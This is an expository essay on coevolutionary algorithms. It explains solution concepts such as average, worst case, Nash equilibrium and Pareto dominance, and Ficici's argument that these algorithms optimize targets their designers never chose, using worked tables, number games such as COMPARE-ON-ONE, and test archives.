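# Coevolutionary pathologies: gaming, or optimization of a target nobody chose?

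## Coevolutionary algorithms and what counts as a solution

A coevolutionary algorithm is a computer search method that scores each possible solution by how it fares against other things evolving alongside it. Like other methods in evolutionary computation, it is modeled on natural selection. It keeps a population of possible solutions, discards the worse ones, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores solutions with a fixed formula, called the fitness function. A coevolutionary algorithm might instead score a checkers player on its games against other evolving players, or a sorting program on lists of numbers that are also evolving.

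Researchers began working seriously on the idea around 1990 and soon found that coevolving populations could cycle or stop improving. In 2004 the computer scientist Sevan Ficici argued that these failures have a common cause, which is that every coevolutionary algorithm optimizes some definition of a solution, often one its designer never chose. To judge that claim, we need to know what a definition of a solution is and how an algorithm can have one that nobody wrote down.

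### How a run works

Coevolutionary algorithms evolve candidates, which are possible solutions, and tests, which are whatever the candidates face, such as an opponent, a partner or an instance of the problem. Candidates and tests often form separate populations, but in a game such as chess one population can serve as both, since every player is a candidate and also a test for the others.

An interaction function g gives the outcome g(c, t) when candidate c faces test t. In the simplest case the outcome is a number, and a higher number is better for the candidate. Service (2008), in *Co-optimization*, describes g as a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each test. For any nontrivial problem, the table is far too large to compute in full, so a run fills in only a few cells at a time.

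The program first fills both populations at random. It then runs candidates against tests and combines each candidate's outcomes into a single score, usually a sum or an average. It scores the tests too, and in a competitive set-up the tests gain what the candidates lose. High scorers reproduce and low scorers drop out (selection). The offspring differ from their parents because the program mutates them, combines two parents, or does both (variation). The program repeats these steps with the new populations until the computing time runs out.

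Two of these steps leave the programmer with choices that look like routine details. One is which players compete against each other. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, calculates that matching every member of a population of N against every other takes (N² − N)/2 matches, or 4,950 for a population of 100. Pairing the members off takes only 50, but a player that draws a weak opponent then looks better than it is. A popular compromise is to match everyone against the best player of the previous generation, which takes 100 matches and judges every player against the same single opponent.

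The programmer must also decide how to combine the outcomes. Adding them up takes one line of code, and the programmer can easily write it without noticing that it commits the search to a goal.

### Why anyone scores things this way

The simplest reason to use a coevolutionary algorithm is that there may be no alternative. *Coevolutionary Principles* (Popovici, Bucci and colleagues, 2012) describes these algorithms as methods for problems where a function for evaluating potential solutions does not exist or is unknown. Nobody can write down a formula for the quality of a chess strategy, for example, so it has to be tested by playing it against opponents. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* gives a similar example from engineering, in which valves must be placed in a network of water pipes so that the network is resilient when parts of it break. The resilience of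 a valve layout can only be judged against particular damage, and there are an enormous number of ways to damage a large network.

The other reason is the hope of an arms race. If the tests evolve to defeat the candidates, the candidates have to improve, which forces harder tests, and nobody has to design the curriculum. Early enthusiasts expected difficulty to rise in step with ability, changing opponents to favour general skill over narrow tricks, and constant change to get populations out of dead ends.

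The experiment that made the idea famous evolved sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares two positions in a list and swaps the entries if they are in the wrong order. The goal is to use as few steps as possible. For lists of 16 entries, mathematicians had reduced the count from 65 steps in 1962 to 60 in 1969. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, first tried ordinary evolution. He kept 65,536 networks, scored each by the share of a random sample of lists that it sorted correctly, let the better half reproduce, and ran this for up to 5,000 generations. His best network needed 65 steps.

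He saw two problems. The population settled on a few decent designs that could not improve without first getting worse. The tests also became too easy. After the first few generations, almost every viable network sorted most of the lists, so the scores barely distinguished good networks from mediocre ones.

So Hillis let the tests evolve. Each of his "parasites" was a group of 10 to 20 lists. It shared a grid position with one network and scored a point for every list that network failed to sort. Once many networks shared a flaw, parasites that exposed it scored well and spread, so the flaw was no longer an advantage. The best network now needed 61 steps, one more than the human record.

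Hillis's result is good, but the comparison behind it was less well controlled than its reputation suggests. Miconi points out that, besides adding parasites, the coevolutionary version used positions on the grid to decide which tests a network would face. The runs with parasites also lasted tens of thousands of generations, though this matters less than it might seem, because Hillis reports that runs with fixed scoring tended to get stuck after a few hundred. Evolving the tests can clearly help, but we cannot tell how much of the improvement from 65 to 61 came from the coevolution itself.

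Miconi also points out that Hillis could measure the quality of a network directly. A network that correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort any list, so testing a 16-entry network on all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such lists shows whether it works, and anyone can count its steps. Hillis used coevolution because it was efficient and could check afterwards that the networks had improved, whereas a researcher who coevolves chess players has no such check.

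### Scores against present company

Selection depends on a candidate's subjective fitness, which is how well it does against the tests it currently faces. Its objective fitness is its quality by some outside standard. *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (Watson and Pollack, 2001) makes the same distinction between a player's perceived performance and its performance by an external metric.

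Players in a population can get better or worse without any change in how often they beat one another. If they each win about half their games against the others, they may all be improving at the same rate, standing still, or getting worse together. Miconi quotes the biologists Dawkins and Krebs, who remarked that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than Eocene predators were at catching Eocene prey, and yet might massacre the Eocene prey.

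Miconi clears up the confusion by distinguishing three kinds of progress according to which opponents are used in the comparison. Local progress means that new individuals do better than their ancestors against the current opponents. Historical progress means that they do better against every opponent the run has produced so far, and global progress means that they do better against all possible opponents. Natural selection produces local progress but doesn't guarantee the other two kinds. A programmer can enforce historical progress with an archive of past individuals that newcomers must also face. People generally want global progress, but no mechanism can enforce it directly, because that would require results against opponents not yet encountered.

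This is also Miconi's answer to the hope that an arms race will produce progress: he asks, "movement to where?" Selection adapts each side to its current opponents, so the tests and candidates may both keep changing without necessarily making any cumulative progress.

Researchers have standard names for the failures they met in practice. In cycling, a population returns to strategies it had earlier dropped as inferior. In disengagement, one population becomes so much stronger than the other that all members of a population get the same score, leaving no differences for selection to act on. In focusing, candidates improve whatever skill or trick works against their current opponents and lose their other skills. In overspecialization, candidates make progress on only some of a task's underlying objectives.

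Choosing the best candidate from the results would still be a problem even if all four pathologies came from poor information and a computer were fast enough to remove them by playing every candidate against every test. Miconi imagines a player that beats every opponent except Z, while Z loses to everyone except that player. Although Z wins when the two meet, hardly anyone would call Z the better player.

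### Solution concepts

A solution concept is a rule that determines, given all the outcomes, what counts as a solution. In Service's account, it specifies the form of a solution, which may be a single candidate, a set of candidates, a mixture of candidates played with certain probabilities, or a team with one member from each population. It also divides everything of that form into solutions and non-solutions. Service defines the usual concepts formally, and a small table can show how far they differ. The table has four candidates and three tests, and higher values are better for the candidate.

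| Candidate | T1 | T2 | T3 | Average | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The most demanding rule would accept only a candidate that is at least as good as every rival on every test. No candidate in the table qualifies, since A is best on T1 and T2 but C is best on T3, so choosing a solution requires a weaker rule. Service notes that many real problems also have no such candidate, because doing better on one test means doing worse on another.

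The most common one is maximum expected utility, which takes the candidate with the highest average score. Write c′ for any rival candidate and let t be a test drawn at random, each test being equally likely. Then c is a solution if

E[g(c, t)] ≥ E[g(c′, t)] for every c′,

where E stands for the average over t. Where a candidate can only pass or fail, this amounts to counting the tests it passes. In the table the solution is A, with 6.67 against B's 6. The zero on T3 does A no lasting harm, because two tens make up for it.

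The worst-case rule, or maximin, allows no such compensation. It judges a candidate by its lowest score alone, so that c is a solution if

minₜ g(c, t) ≥ minₜ g(c′, t) for every c′.

Now A and C both score 0, B ranks first with 6, and D ranks second with 5. The rule suits a designer who expects an adversary to find the weakest spot, or who cannot tolerate a single disaster.

The Nash equilibrium comes from game theory and treats the tests as a player too. Each player i has a strategy αᵢ, which may be a mixture, meaning a set of probabilities with which the player picks among its options. The strategies together form an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing its own while the others keep theirs:

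E[gᵢ(α₁, …, αᵢ, …, αₙ)] ≥ E[gᵢ(α₁, …, βᵢ, …, αₙ)] for every player i and every alternative βᵢ,

where gᵢ is the payoff to player i. For the table, suppose that the test player gains exactly what the candidate player loses. No pair of single choices is stable. If the candidate player settles on B and the test player on T3, then the candidate player would do better to switch to C and collect 9. That makes T1 attractive to the test player, since C scores nothing there. Against T1 the best choice is A, and against A the best test is T3 again.

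Mixing on the test side stops the chase. Let q be the probability of T3, with T1 and T2 sharing the remainder. A then earns 10(1 − q) on average, C earns 9q, D earns 5 and B earns 6 whatever happens. B is the best reply as long as 10(1 − q) ≤ 6 and 9q ≤ 6, which is to say as long as q lies between 0.4 and 2/3. The test player has no reason to move either, because B scores 6 on everything. So B is an equilibrium choice, and it is the only candidate that appears in any equilibrium of this game. (If the test player sets q at one half, every other candidate earns 5 or less.)

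The equilibrium and the worst case agree on B partly by luck. They would differ in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, where each of the three moves has the same worst result, a loss, and the equilibrium is to play all three with equal probability. The solution there is the mixture rather than any single member of the population.

Pareto dominance avoids adding scores from different tests together. A candidate c dominates c′ if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one:

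g(c, t) ≥ g(c′, t) for every t, and g(c, t) > g(c′, t) for some t.

The solution is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. B dominates D, scoring 6 against 5 on every test, so D is excluded. A stays because no other candidate matches its scores of 10. C has the worst average of the four, but it stays because no other candidate reaches 9 on T3. B stays because A fails T3 and C fails the other two tests, so neither dominates it. The solution is therefore {A, B, C}, and someone must still choose from it if only one candidate can be used.

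With many tests, the set of undominated candidates can grow until it is nearly useless. *Solution as Set of Maximal Candidates*, a lecture slide, applies the rule of keeping every undominated candidate to rock-paper-scissors, and all three moves remain. Miconi reports experiments by Ficici and the computer scientist Jordan Pollack in which more than 75 percent of everything the search had explored was undominated. An evolutionary algorithm has to select some individuals over others, and a rule that keeps three quarters of them provides little basis for doing so.

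### A choice of rule is a choice of goal

Depending on the rule, the same twelve numbers lead to A, B, or the set of A, B and C as the solution. None of the rules contains a mistake, and further measurement would not help because the table is complete. All the rules reject D, which loses to B on every test. They disagree only where one candidate's gain on one test must be weighed against another candidate's gain on a different test, and how to weigh those gains depends on what the designer wants to achieve.

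Suppose the candidates are layouts of valves and the tests are three kinds of damage to the pipes. If the three are equally common and the score is the number of buildings that keep their water, A is the best layout because it keeps the most buildings supplied on average. If the pipes feed the fire hoses of a ship under attack, and the enemy may well find out where the valves are, B is the better choice and A would be disastrous. An engineer who wants a shortlist to compare on price would ask for the Pareto set. The table doesn't show which of these the designer needs.

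A designer who has settled on the average still has to decide how many times each kind of difficulty should appear in the list of tests, because the average depends on it. T1 and T2 give identical results for every candidate, so they could be counted as one test. Without T2, the averages become 5 for A, 6 for B, 4.5 for C and 5 for D, so B now wins. The worst-case, equilibrium and Pareto answers do not change. In practice, few people consider this repetition when they draw up a list of tests.

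In a coevolutionary run, the list of tests comes from the current population rather than from anyone's choice, and an average over current opponents weights each test by the share of the population that selection has given it. The arithmetic is the same as for the equilibrium. A has the highest subjective fitness while T3 makes up less than 40 percent of the tests, B has the highest between 40 percent and two thirds, and C has the highest beyond that. With T3 at 80 percent, C averages 7.2 against 6 for B and 2 for A, so selection will spread C through the population, although C has the lowest average of the four when each test counts once.

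## The argument that the algorithm optimizes a target nobody chose

A designer who wanted the best average, with each test counted once, and got a population full of C would probably conclude that the search had failed. In his doctoral thesis, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2004), Sevan Ficici offered another explanation: a search like this may be working well, but toward something its designer did not want. His argument runs roughly as follows:

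1. Every coevolutionary algorithm implements some solution concept, "whether by design or by accident".
2. The algorithm optimizes according to the concept it implements.
3. The implemented concept may differ from the intended one, which is the one the designer had in mind.
4. Disappointing results are therefore often a sign that the two concepts do not match.

The argument for the first premise is that a program that keeps some candidates and discards others needs a rule for doing so, and the rule favours certain candidates whether or not the programmer thought about which. In the run that ended with C, the programmer chose to average the outcomes, but nobody chose to let T3 count for 80 percent of the score.

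The second premise allows for an algorithm failing to reach its target. *Runtime analysis of competitive co-evolutionary algorithms for maximin optimisation of a bilinear function* (2022) describes settings in which a coevolutionary algorithm needs exponential time, which soon becomes impractical as the problem grows, even though the goal is definite (the best worst-case value of a simple function). So a mismatch is only one possible cause of failure, and each case needs evidence that it was the actual cause.

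The right fix depends on the cause of the failure. A larger population or more matches will help if the search was too weak, but if the target was wrong, they will only make the algorithm reach the wrong result sooner.

Other researchers took up the idea. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* (2019) calls it an insight of the field that designers should first consider which solution concept they want. The computer scientist Anthony Bucci, who later co-wrote a critical paper on the subject, says on his academic home page that Ficici's idea was "important in clarifying what coevolutionary algorithms do".

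### A search that forgets nothing

A coevolving population may get worse because it has forgotten a good candidate, or the test that would have exposed a bad one. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, ruled out forgetting by assuming an algorithm that stores everything it discovers and periodically reports the best solution found so far. He asked whether the reports would improve monotonically, meaning that they never get worse. The answer depends on the solution concept. The Nash equilibrium guarantees monotonic improvement, but picking the best scorer, as a conventional coevolutionary algorithm does, doesn't.

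Two candidates from the earlier table show why. A scores 10 on T1, 10 on T2 and 0 on T3, and B scores 6 on each. Suppose the search already has both candidates but discovers the tests one at a time, in the order T1, T3, T2.

| Tests known | A's average | B's average | Best scorer | Candidate in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 10 | 6 | A | A |
| T1, T3 | 5 | 6 | B | B |
| T1, T3, T2 | 6.67 | 6 | A | B |

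A is the right answer for a designer who wants the best average over all three tests. The best-scorer rule reports A when the search has encountered one test, B when it has encountered two, and A again when it has encountered all three. The second report is worse than the first, although the search had encountered more tests by then and had discarded none.

While T1 is the only known test, the equilibrium pairs A with T1. Discovering T3 ends this equilibrium, because A scores nothing on T3, so the test player does better by switching to it. The search never discards T3, so A with T1 can never be an equilibrium again. The new equilibrium pairs B with a mixture of T1 and T3. It remains an equilibrium after the search finds T2, because T2 gives the same results as T1.

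The same reasoning applies to any game. One profitable move proves that a pair of strategies is not in equilibrium, and no later discovery can change that. No single result can settle an average in this way while tests remain undiscovered, because later good results can offset earlier bad ones.

Jung and Rowe (2013), in *Convergence of preference functions*, give the property a compact form. Write f(a) for the set of solutions that a rule selects when the available information is a, and a ≤ b when b contains at least the information in a. Ficici's monotonic concepts are those for which

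f(a) ∩ f(c) ⊆ f(b) whenever a ≤ b ≤ c.

Jung and Rowe call a rule convex if, whenever it selects a solution both early and late, it also selects it in between, so a solution that drops out never comes back. They avoid "monotonic" because it already has a different meaning for functions of this kind. The best-scorer rule is not convex, since it selects A, drops it and selects it again.

Pareto dominance fails the condition too. Suppose the search starts with only A and T3, so it reports A. It drops A when it finds B, which beats A by 6 to 0 on T3, the only test known so far. It takes A back when it finds T1, on which A scores 10. Ficici proposed a modified version that keeps dropped candidates out. But Jung and Rowe point out that his version can break ties differently depending on the order in which the search ran its tests, so it would not work where several populations merge or share what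 they have found.

### What counts as getting better

A search that never returns to a dropped solution is not obviously improving. To connect the two properties, Ficici defined an order on solutions called weak preference. In Jung and Rowe's version, y ranks at least as high as x if, whenever x is a solution, further discoveries could make y a solution. Under the best-scorer rule, A ranks above B, because whenever B is the best scorer, A will replace it once the search has discovered the whole table, and B cannot return after that. The move from A to B was therefore a step down in the rule's own ordering. Jung and Rowe prove that under convex rules, a dropped solution never ranks at least as high as the one that replaces it.

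This standard comes from the solution concept, and the designer may not share it. Under the equilibrium rule, the report changes from A to B and stays there. Nothing has gone wrong by the rule's own order, but a designer who wanted the best average has lost 0.67 points. Ficici's guarantee is useful only if the designer wants the equilibrium, and his thesis had already made this point about solution concepts in general.

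The guarantee also applies to the whole equilibrium and not to the candidate in it. Imagine a steady candidate that scores 5 on everything and a risky one that scores 6 on one test and 0 on another. The search first knows the steady candidate and the test on which the risky one gets 6. It then finds the risky candidate, which replaces the steady one, and finally the other test, which brings the steady one back. The pair itself does not repeat, since the steady candidate now faces a mixture of both tests. But a designer who looks only at candidates will see an old answer return. (This cannot happen when one population plays against itself and the solution is a single strategy, pure or mixed, that is a best reply to itself.)

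Steady progress need not lead to a solution either. Jung and Rowe describe a game where the players are whole numbers and the larger number wins. If a rule selects the unbeaten player among those found so far, the champion changes each time the search finds a larger number. Old champions never return, so the rule is convex. But every whole number loses to a larger one, so the search improves forever without reaching a solution.

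All these results assume perfect memory. An ordinary program can find an equilibrium and then lose it, because it discards most of what it generates. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, develop a way to prove when an algorithm will reliably keep a strict equilibrium, in which any player who deviates alone does worse. Whether the algorithm keeps it depends on how the search behaves, which cannot be determined from the solution concept alone.

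### The price of monotonic progress

Ficici proposed that algorithms should climb the weak preference order. Bucci and Pollack (2007), in *Thoughts on solution concepts*, show that algorithms which do so are vulnerable to a kind of bloat. In evolutionary computation, bloat means that solutions grow without getting correspondingly better. They first rewrite weak preference as an order on sets, in which one set ranks above another if it contains the other. An algorithm can therefore climb the order by adding members to a set, even if they are useless.

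Researchers had seen this kind of bloat several times in practice, and Bucci and Pollack suggest that climbing weak preference may have caused it. Their proof shows that the danger exists, but its role in the earlier runs remains a hypothesis. The proof still counts against Ficici's recommendation, though it fits his diagnosis rather well. A designer who adopts weak preference as a guide to progress gives the algorithm a target, and bigger solutions may satisfy that target without being what the designer wanted.

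The other reply is that even if an algorithm's reports never get worse, they may still be poor when the computing time runs out. Archives of past candidates and tests can guarantee this monotonicity for several solution concepts, but *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* notes that no bounds were available on how fast the results improve, so reaching a given accuracy might take an infeasible amount of time.

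*Monotonicity versus performance in co-optimization* (Popovici and De Jong, 2009) contrasts the two aims named in its title. It is also one of the papers that compared algorithms by their average performance over all possible problems. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* credits it with helping to show that some algorithms do better than others on this measure when the goal is the best total score, even if every possible problem is equally likely.

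The same source gives a small example of the conflict. There are three candidates and two tests, and each meeting produces a penalty of 0 or 1, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tables of results. All of them are equally likely, and the goal is the lowest total penalty. At the start, every candidate has an expected total of 1. Suppose the program tries the first candidate on one test and sees a penalty of 1. That candidate's expected total rises to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the other two stay at 1, so the best choice is to report one of the two untested candidates. The usual practice of reporting the tested candidate with the best average so far would select the first candidate, because it is the only one tested.

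Suppose the program in this example reported the first candidate at the start, when all three were tied, and the second after the penalty. If the second then gets a penalty on both tests, its total is 2 and the third becomes the best report. If the third also gets two penalties, the first is the best choice again, with an expected total of 1.5. Every report was the best available guess, yet the program has gone back to a candidate it had dropped. A designer who wants the best guess at every stage therefore has to give up monotonicity, the promise never to go back.

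Both replies are consistent with algorithms having solution concepts, but they show that choosing the concept leaves other decisions open, such as how to search and what to report when the search has to stop early.

### Is the claim empty?

The more serious objection to Ficici is that any behaviour can be described as optimizing something. In Jung and Rowe's notation, f can be any function from information to choices, and they explain how to make it depend on the order of events as well. So a program that picks candidates by some fixed but pointless procedure also has an f, and someone could declare that its solution concept is "whatever this program reports". Every algorithm would then achieve its target perfectly, and telling a disappointed designer that the implemented and intended concepts do not match would only restate that the designer is disappointed.

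The claim has content only if we can work out the implemented concept from the selection rule, before looking at the results, and then use it to predict something. Ficici's 2005 result passes this test, because he could tell from the rule alone which of two searches, both with perfect memory, might later return something worse. We can apply a similar test to individual failures. We use the following checks, which come from neither Ficici nor his critics, to sort the cases in the later sections.

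1. Does the failure survive exact evaluation and unlimited search?
2. Does it vanish when only the aggregation rule changes?
3. Did the score track the goal until optimized candidates broke the link?

If a failure disappears once the algorithm can play every match and try every candidate, the target was right and the fault was in the search or its estimates. The move from A to B and back is such a failure for a designer who wants the best average, because a search with information on all three tests would report A. The worse report in the example is therefore not caused by a wrong target, and Ficici's theorem shows that the choice of rule affects what a search reports while its information is incomplete.

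In the run that ended with C, by contrast, playing more matches against the same population would only confirm that C has the highest average there. A longer run would not settle on A either, because T3 spreads whenever A is common. "Exact evaluation" has to mean the algorithm's own evaluation carried out without error, because if we could substitute a better one, we could call every wrong target a measurement problem.

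Changing only the aggregation rule gives more direct evidence. We keep the candidates, tests, outcomes and computing budget the same, but count T1, T2 and T3 equally, whatever their shares of the population. A then wins and C comes last, so the weighting was responsible for C's earlier win. If C had still won, Ficici's explanation would have been wrong for this case, so the explanation is testable.

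The check can mislead, though, because a new rule may also make the search easier. In Hillis's first experiment, a rule that distinguished between the nearly tied sorting networks might have produced better ones without changing which network counted as best. Before we attribute the problem to the old target, we need to know whether unlimited search under the old rule would have solved it.

### Where gaming comes in

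Some scores are good guides until a candidate exploits them. Suppose a simulator scores valve layouts for a network of water pipes, and a programming fault makes it report full pressure whenever two valves overlap. Ordinary layouts have no overlapping valves, so the simulator agrees well with real pipes. Then selection finds a layout with overlapping valves, which gets the top score but would leave buildings without water.

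Exact evaluation would not help, because the simulator would give that layout the same high score every time. Changing the aggregation rule might not help either if the fault affects every kind of damage. We have to compare the scores with an outside measure of the goal to recognize the failure, first for ordinary layouts and then for the highest-scoring ones that selection has kept.

AI researchers call this specification gaming. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, in *Specification gaming* (2020), define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. The overlapping valves clearly qualify, but the definition also covers wrong targets. If the specification is to supply the most buildings on average, layout A satisfies it, even though A would be a disaster on a ship under attack. Yet A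 exploits nothing, since its zero on T3 was in the table from the beginning and the average was never a good measure of safety under attack. It is useful to reserve "gaming" for cases where a score ordinarily tracks the goal and a candidate raises the score in a way that makes it stop doing so.

Coevolution makes this distinction harder to make, because the meaning of a score changes with the opponents. In the run that ended with C, the average over current tests agreed with the designer's goal while the three tests were equally common, but not later. The agreement ended because the algorithm's own selection changed the mix of tests. C's results on each test stayed the same throughout, so this is a case of a wrong target rather than gaming.

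## Focusing and overspecialization in number games

These checks require knowing how good the candidates really are, which is possible in few real problems. Watson and Pollack's 2001 study used three games in which it is easy. Each player is a number or a list of numbers, and higher numbers are better by definition. The experimenter can read a player's objective fitness from those numbers, while the algorithm receives only the result of each contest.

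### Three games

In the simplest game described in Noble's lecture slides, *Co-evolutionary Design II*, each player is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 evolve side by side, and a player's subjective fitness is its record against 15 members of the other population. Noble reports that both populations climbed to the top of the scale. When each player met one opponent instead of 15, the populations periodically disengaged.

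In what we can call the most-different game, each player has ten whole numbers, and the best possible player has a 10 in every position. Two players are compared only in the position where they differ most, and the one with the higher number there wins. A large lead in one position therefore outweighs smaller deficits in all the others. In a version with three numbers, for example, (7, 2, 2) beats (4, 4, 4) because it leads by 3 in the first position and trails by only 2 in the others, although its total is 11 against 12. In the runs, players specialized in a few numbers at a time, and true generalists never evolved.

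The most-similar game turns the rule round, so that only the number on which the players are closest counts. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, give an example of what can follow. With 1 added to each of their numbers to avoid negative values, it runs like this:

- (1, 1) beats (0, 3) on the first number.
- (0, 3) beats (3, 2) on the second number.
- (3, 2) beats (1, 1) on the second number.

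The outcomes are intransitive, meaning that they form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. In the runs, selection pushed objective fitness down because the worse players were winning. Noble stresses that this was not genetic drift, which is random change in a population that selection doesn't cause.

Loops were the usual explanation when a population seemed to cycle. Watson and Pollack concluded that oscillation and failure can also occur without loops, because skill has several dimensions or because winning is not the same as being good. The most-different game is imperfect evidence for this, since its rule allows loops once players have three numbers. (5, 5, 0) beats (7, 2, 2) on the second number, and (4, 4, 4) beats (5, 5, 0) on the third. Together with the contest above, these results form a loop. The specialists in the ten-number runs may therefore have resulted partly from loops as well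 as from neglected skills.

### A test that checks one number

A later game, COMPARE-ON-ONE, produces overspecialization more directly and has become a common benchmark. Jaśkowski and Krawiec, in *Coordinate System Archive for Coevolution*, give its rule. Candidates and tests are both lists of d numbers, none of them negative. A test t finds the position m of its own largest number, and checks the candidate c in that position only:

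c passes t if c[m] ≥ t[m].

Suppose the current tests are (7, 2), (9, 1) and (5, 3). All three have their largest number in first place, so none of them checks the second number. A specialist, (9, 1), passes all three. A generalist, (8, 8), fails the test that requires a 9 and passes the other two. The specialist's subjective fitness is higher, and its 1 in second place does not reduce it.

Now add the tests (2, 7), (1, 9) and (3, 5), which check the second number.

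| Test | What it requires | Specialist (9, 1) | Generalist (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | first number at least 7 | pass | pass |
| (9, 1) | first number at least 9 | pass | fail |
| (5, 3) | first number at least 5 | pass | pass |
| (2, 7) | second number at least 7 | fail | pass |
| (1, 9) | second number at least 9 | fail | fail |
| (3, 5) | second number at least 5 | fail | pass |
| Total passed | | 3 | 4 |

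The generalist now wins by 4 to 3. The scoring rule is the same as before, and only the tests have changed.

The tests evolve too, and they are rewarded when candidates fail them. The test (2, 7) would defeat every candidate in a population of (9, 1) specialists, but tests can only reach the second number by small steps. In Jaśkowski and Krawiec's experiments, a mutation changes a number by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.1. Turning (9, 1) into a test of the second number means closing a gap of 8 between the two numbers. Each mutation closes at most 0.3 of it, by lowering the first number by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.1, so the change takes at least 27 mutations. Until then, the test still checks the first number, but its threshold keeps falling and more candidates pass. Selection therefore tends to remove the test long before it starts to test the second number.

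Meanwhile, the neglected skill decays because the average mutation is −0.05 and nothing selects against a drop in the second number as long as no test checks it. Jaśkowski and Krawiec chose this downward bias, reasoning that random changes in real problems also do more harm than good.

### Too few tests or the wrong average?

This is a wrong target if the choice of tests is part of the solution concept, but a search failure if that choice only helps to estimate the concept.

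If it belongs to the concept, the algorithm's rule is "the best average over the tests now in the population", and the specialist satisfies that rule. Playing every available match gives the same 3 to 2 result. We treated the run that ended with C this way.

On the other reading, the designer wants the best average over all possible tests, and the tests in the population are a sample from which the algorithm estimates it. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, supports this view with a version of the one-number game. A player's subjective fitness there is

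f_sub(x) = (number of sampled opponents that x beats) / μ,

where μ is the size of the sample. Richter shows that this score approaches objective fitness under two conditions: the sample must be large, and the opponents in it must be spread evenly over the range of quality. With 100 opponents from an evenly spread population of 400, the subjective scores already follow the objective ones closely.

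The second condition causes the trouble in COMPARE-ON-ONE. A larger sample reduces chance error, but if the tests in a population check only the first number, a thousand of them provide no more information about the second than three do. If choosing tests is a sampling problem, the problem is bias, which more matches will not fix.

The second of the earlier checks, changing only the aggregation rule, helps to decide between the readings. The specialist does at least as well as the generalist on each of the first three tests and better on one. It is therefore preferred under the average, the worst case, the Nash equilibrium and Pareto dominance. No reasonable way of combining these results could favour the generalist, because they lack the information that would favour it.

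The aggregation rule does matter when both kinds of test exist but in unequal numbers. Suppose a share p of the tests check the first number, and each kind requires 5, 7 or 9 equally often. The specialist passes p of all tests, and the generalist passes two thirds whatever p is. Averaging therefore favours the specialist when p is more than two thirds, while Pareto dominance keeps both candidates at any mixture. This case looks much more like the run that ended with C.

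Unlimited search could solve the problem in COMPARE-ON-ONE, but not in the table with A, B and C. Suppose no number can exceed 10. Then (10, 10) passes every possible test, so no candidate can score higher, whatever tests the population contains. A specialist such as (10, 1) can tie with it while every test checks the first number, but loses once a demanding test of the second appears. The specialist wins in COMPARE-ON-ONE because the search has not yet found the right candidates and tests. The table had no candidate like (10, 10), so a longer run would not have helped.

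Jaśkowski and Krawiec's reason for leaving out crossover also suggests that the difficulty lies in the search. Crossover makes a new candidate by combining parts of two parents, so it could turn (0, 10) and (10, 0) into (10, 10) in one step, which they expected would make the game too easy. It would do this without changing how candidates are scored.

So for a designer who wants the best all-round player, overspecialization in this game is mainly a search and estimation failure, and Ficici's explanation fits it poorly. It fits better when the search has to stop early and someone must choose among imperfect candidates. With two numbers, the amount of test space that a candidate c passes is

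U(c) = (c[1]² + c[2]²) / 2.

If every test with numbers up to 10 is equally likely, the specialist (10, 0) passes 50% of tests and the generalist (7, 7) passes 49%. A designer who cares about the weakest skill would want (7, 7), but maximum expected utility selects (10, 0) even when every test is counted exactly once. Choosing better tests would not correct this, because the target itself is wrong.

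Neither case is gaming. The specialist passes its tests by having the number that they require, and the outcome of every match is correct.

### Keeping the tests that matter

Pareto coevolution selects candidates by Pareto dominance instead of average performance. Noble and Watson tried it on strategies for Texas Hold'em poker in 2001, and Noble reports that it outperformed a standard coevolutionary algorithm. Poker is a fair test because the value of a tactic such as heavy bluffing depends on the opponents. The program could not play every strategy against every other, so it kept the strategies that were undominated within each generation. Noble calls this a noisy, partial view of the full table of results.

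That window has to contain the right tests. With only the first three tests of the example, Pareto selection would have discarded the generalist, just as averaging did.

The rule also becomes less selective as the number of skills grows. If two players have random numbers, the chance that one is at least as good as the other on every skill is 1/2 with two numbers, 1/4 with three, 1/16 with five and 1/512 with ten. With more than a handful of independent skills, one player rarely dominates another. The large undominated share in the experiments that Miconi reports is therefore expected for a problem with several skills.

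Archives address the problem of missing tests. The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) accepts a new candidate only if no archived candidate dominates it, and stores any new test needed to show this. It removes candidates that newer ones dominate but never discards a test. As a result, it progresses monotonically towards the Pareto set, but its collection of tests can grow without limit.

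The Layered Pareto-Coevolution Archive (LAPCA) is meant to limit that growth. It keeps candidates in a chosen number of layers. The first layer holds the undominated candidates, and each later layer holds those that would be undominated if the earlier layers were removed. LAPCA keeps only the tests that distinguish candidates in the same layer or in neighbouring ones. Nobody knows in general how many layers a problem needs.

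Edwin de Jong's MaxSolve keeps the average as its goal and would still rank (10, 0) above (7, 7). It guarantees monotonic progress towards maximum expected utility, and on a test problem it was more efficient than IPCA over a range of parameter settings. The two archives have different targets, however, so a designer would have to compare more than efficiency.

Jaśkowski and Krawiec's own archive, COSA, relies on many tests measuring the same skill at different levels of difficulty. In the example, anyone who fails (5, 3) also fails (7, 2) and (9, 1), so these three tests form a scale for the first number, and (3, 5), (2, 7) and (1, 9) form one for the second. COSA derives these scales from the match results, without needing the skills to be specified. For a single candidate, it then selects the hardest test on each scale that the candidate can pass. It considers candidates in order of their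 weakest skill, best first. If it has sorted the six tests onto these two scales, it starts with (8, 8) and keeps (7, 2) and (2, 7). It also keeps (9, 1), because no other test shows that the specialist is better at anything.

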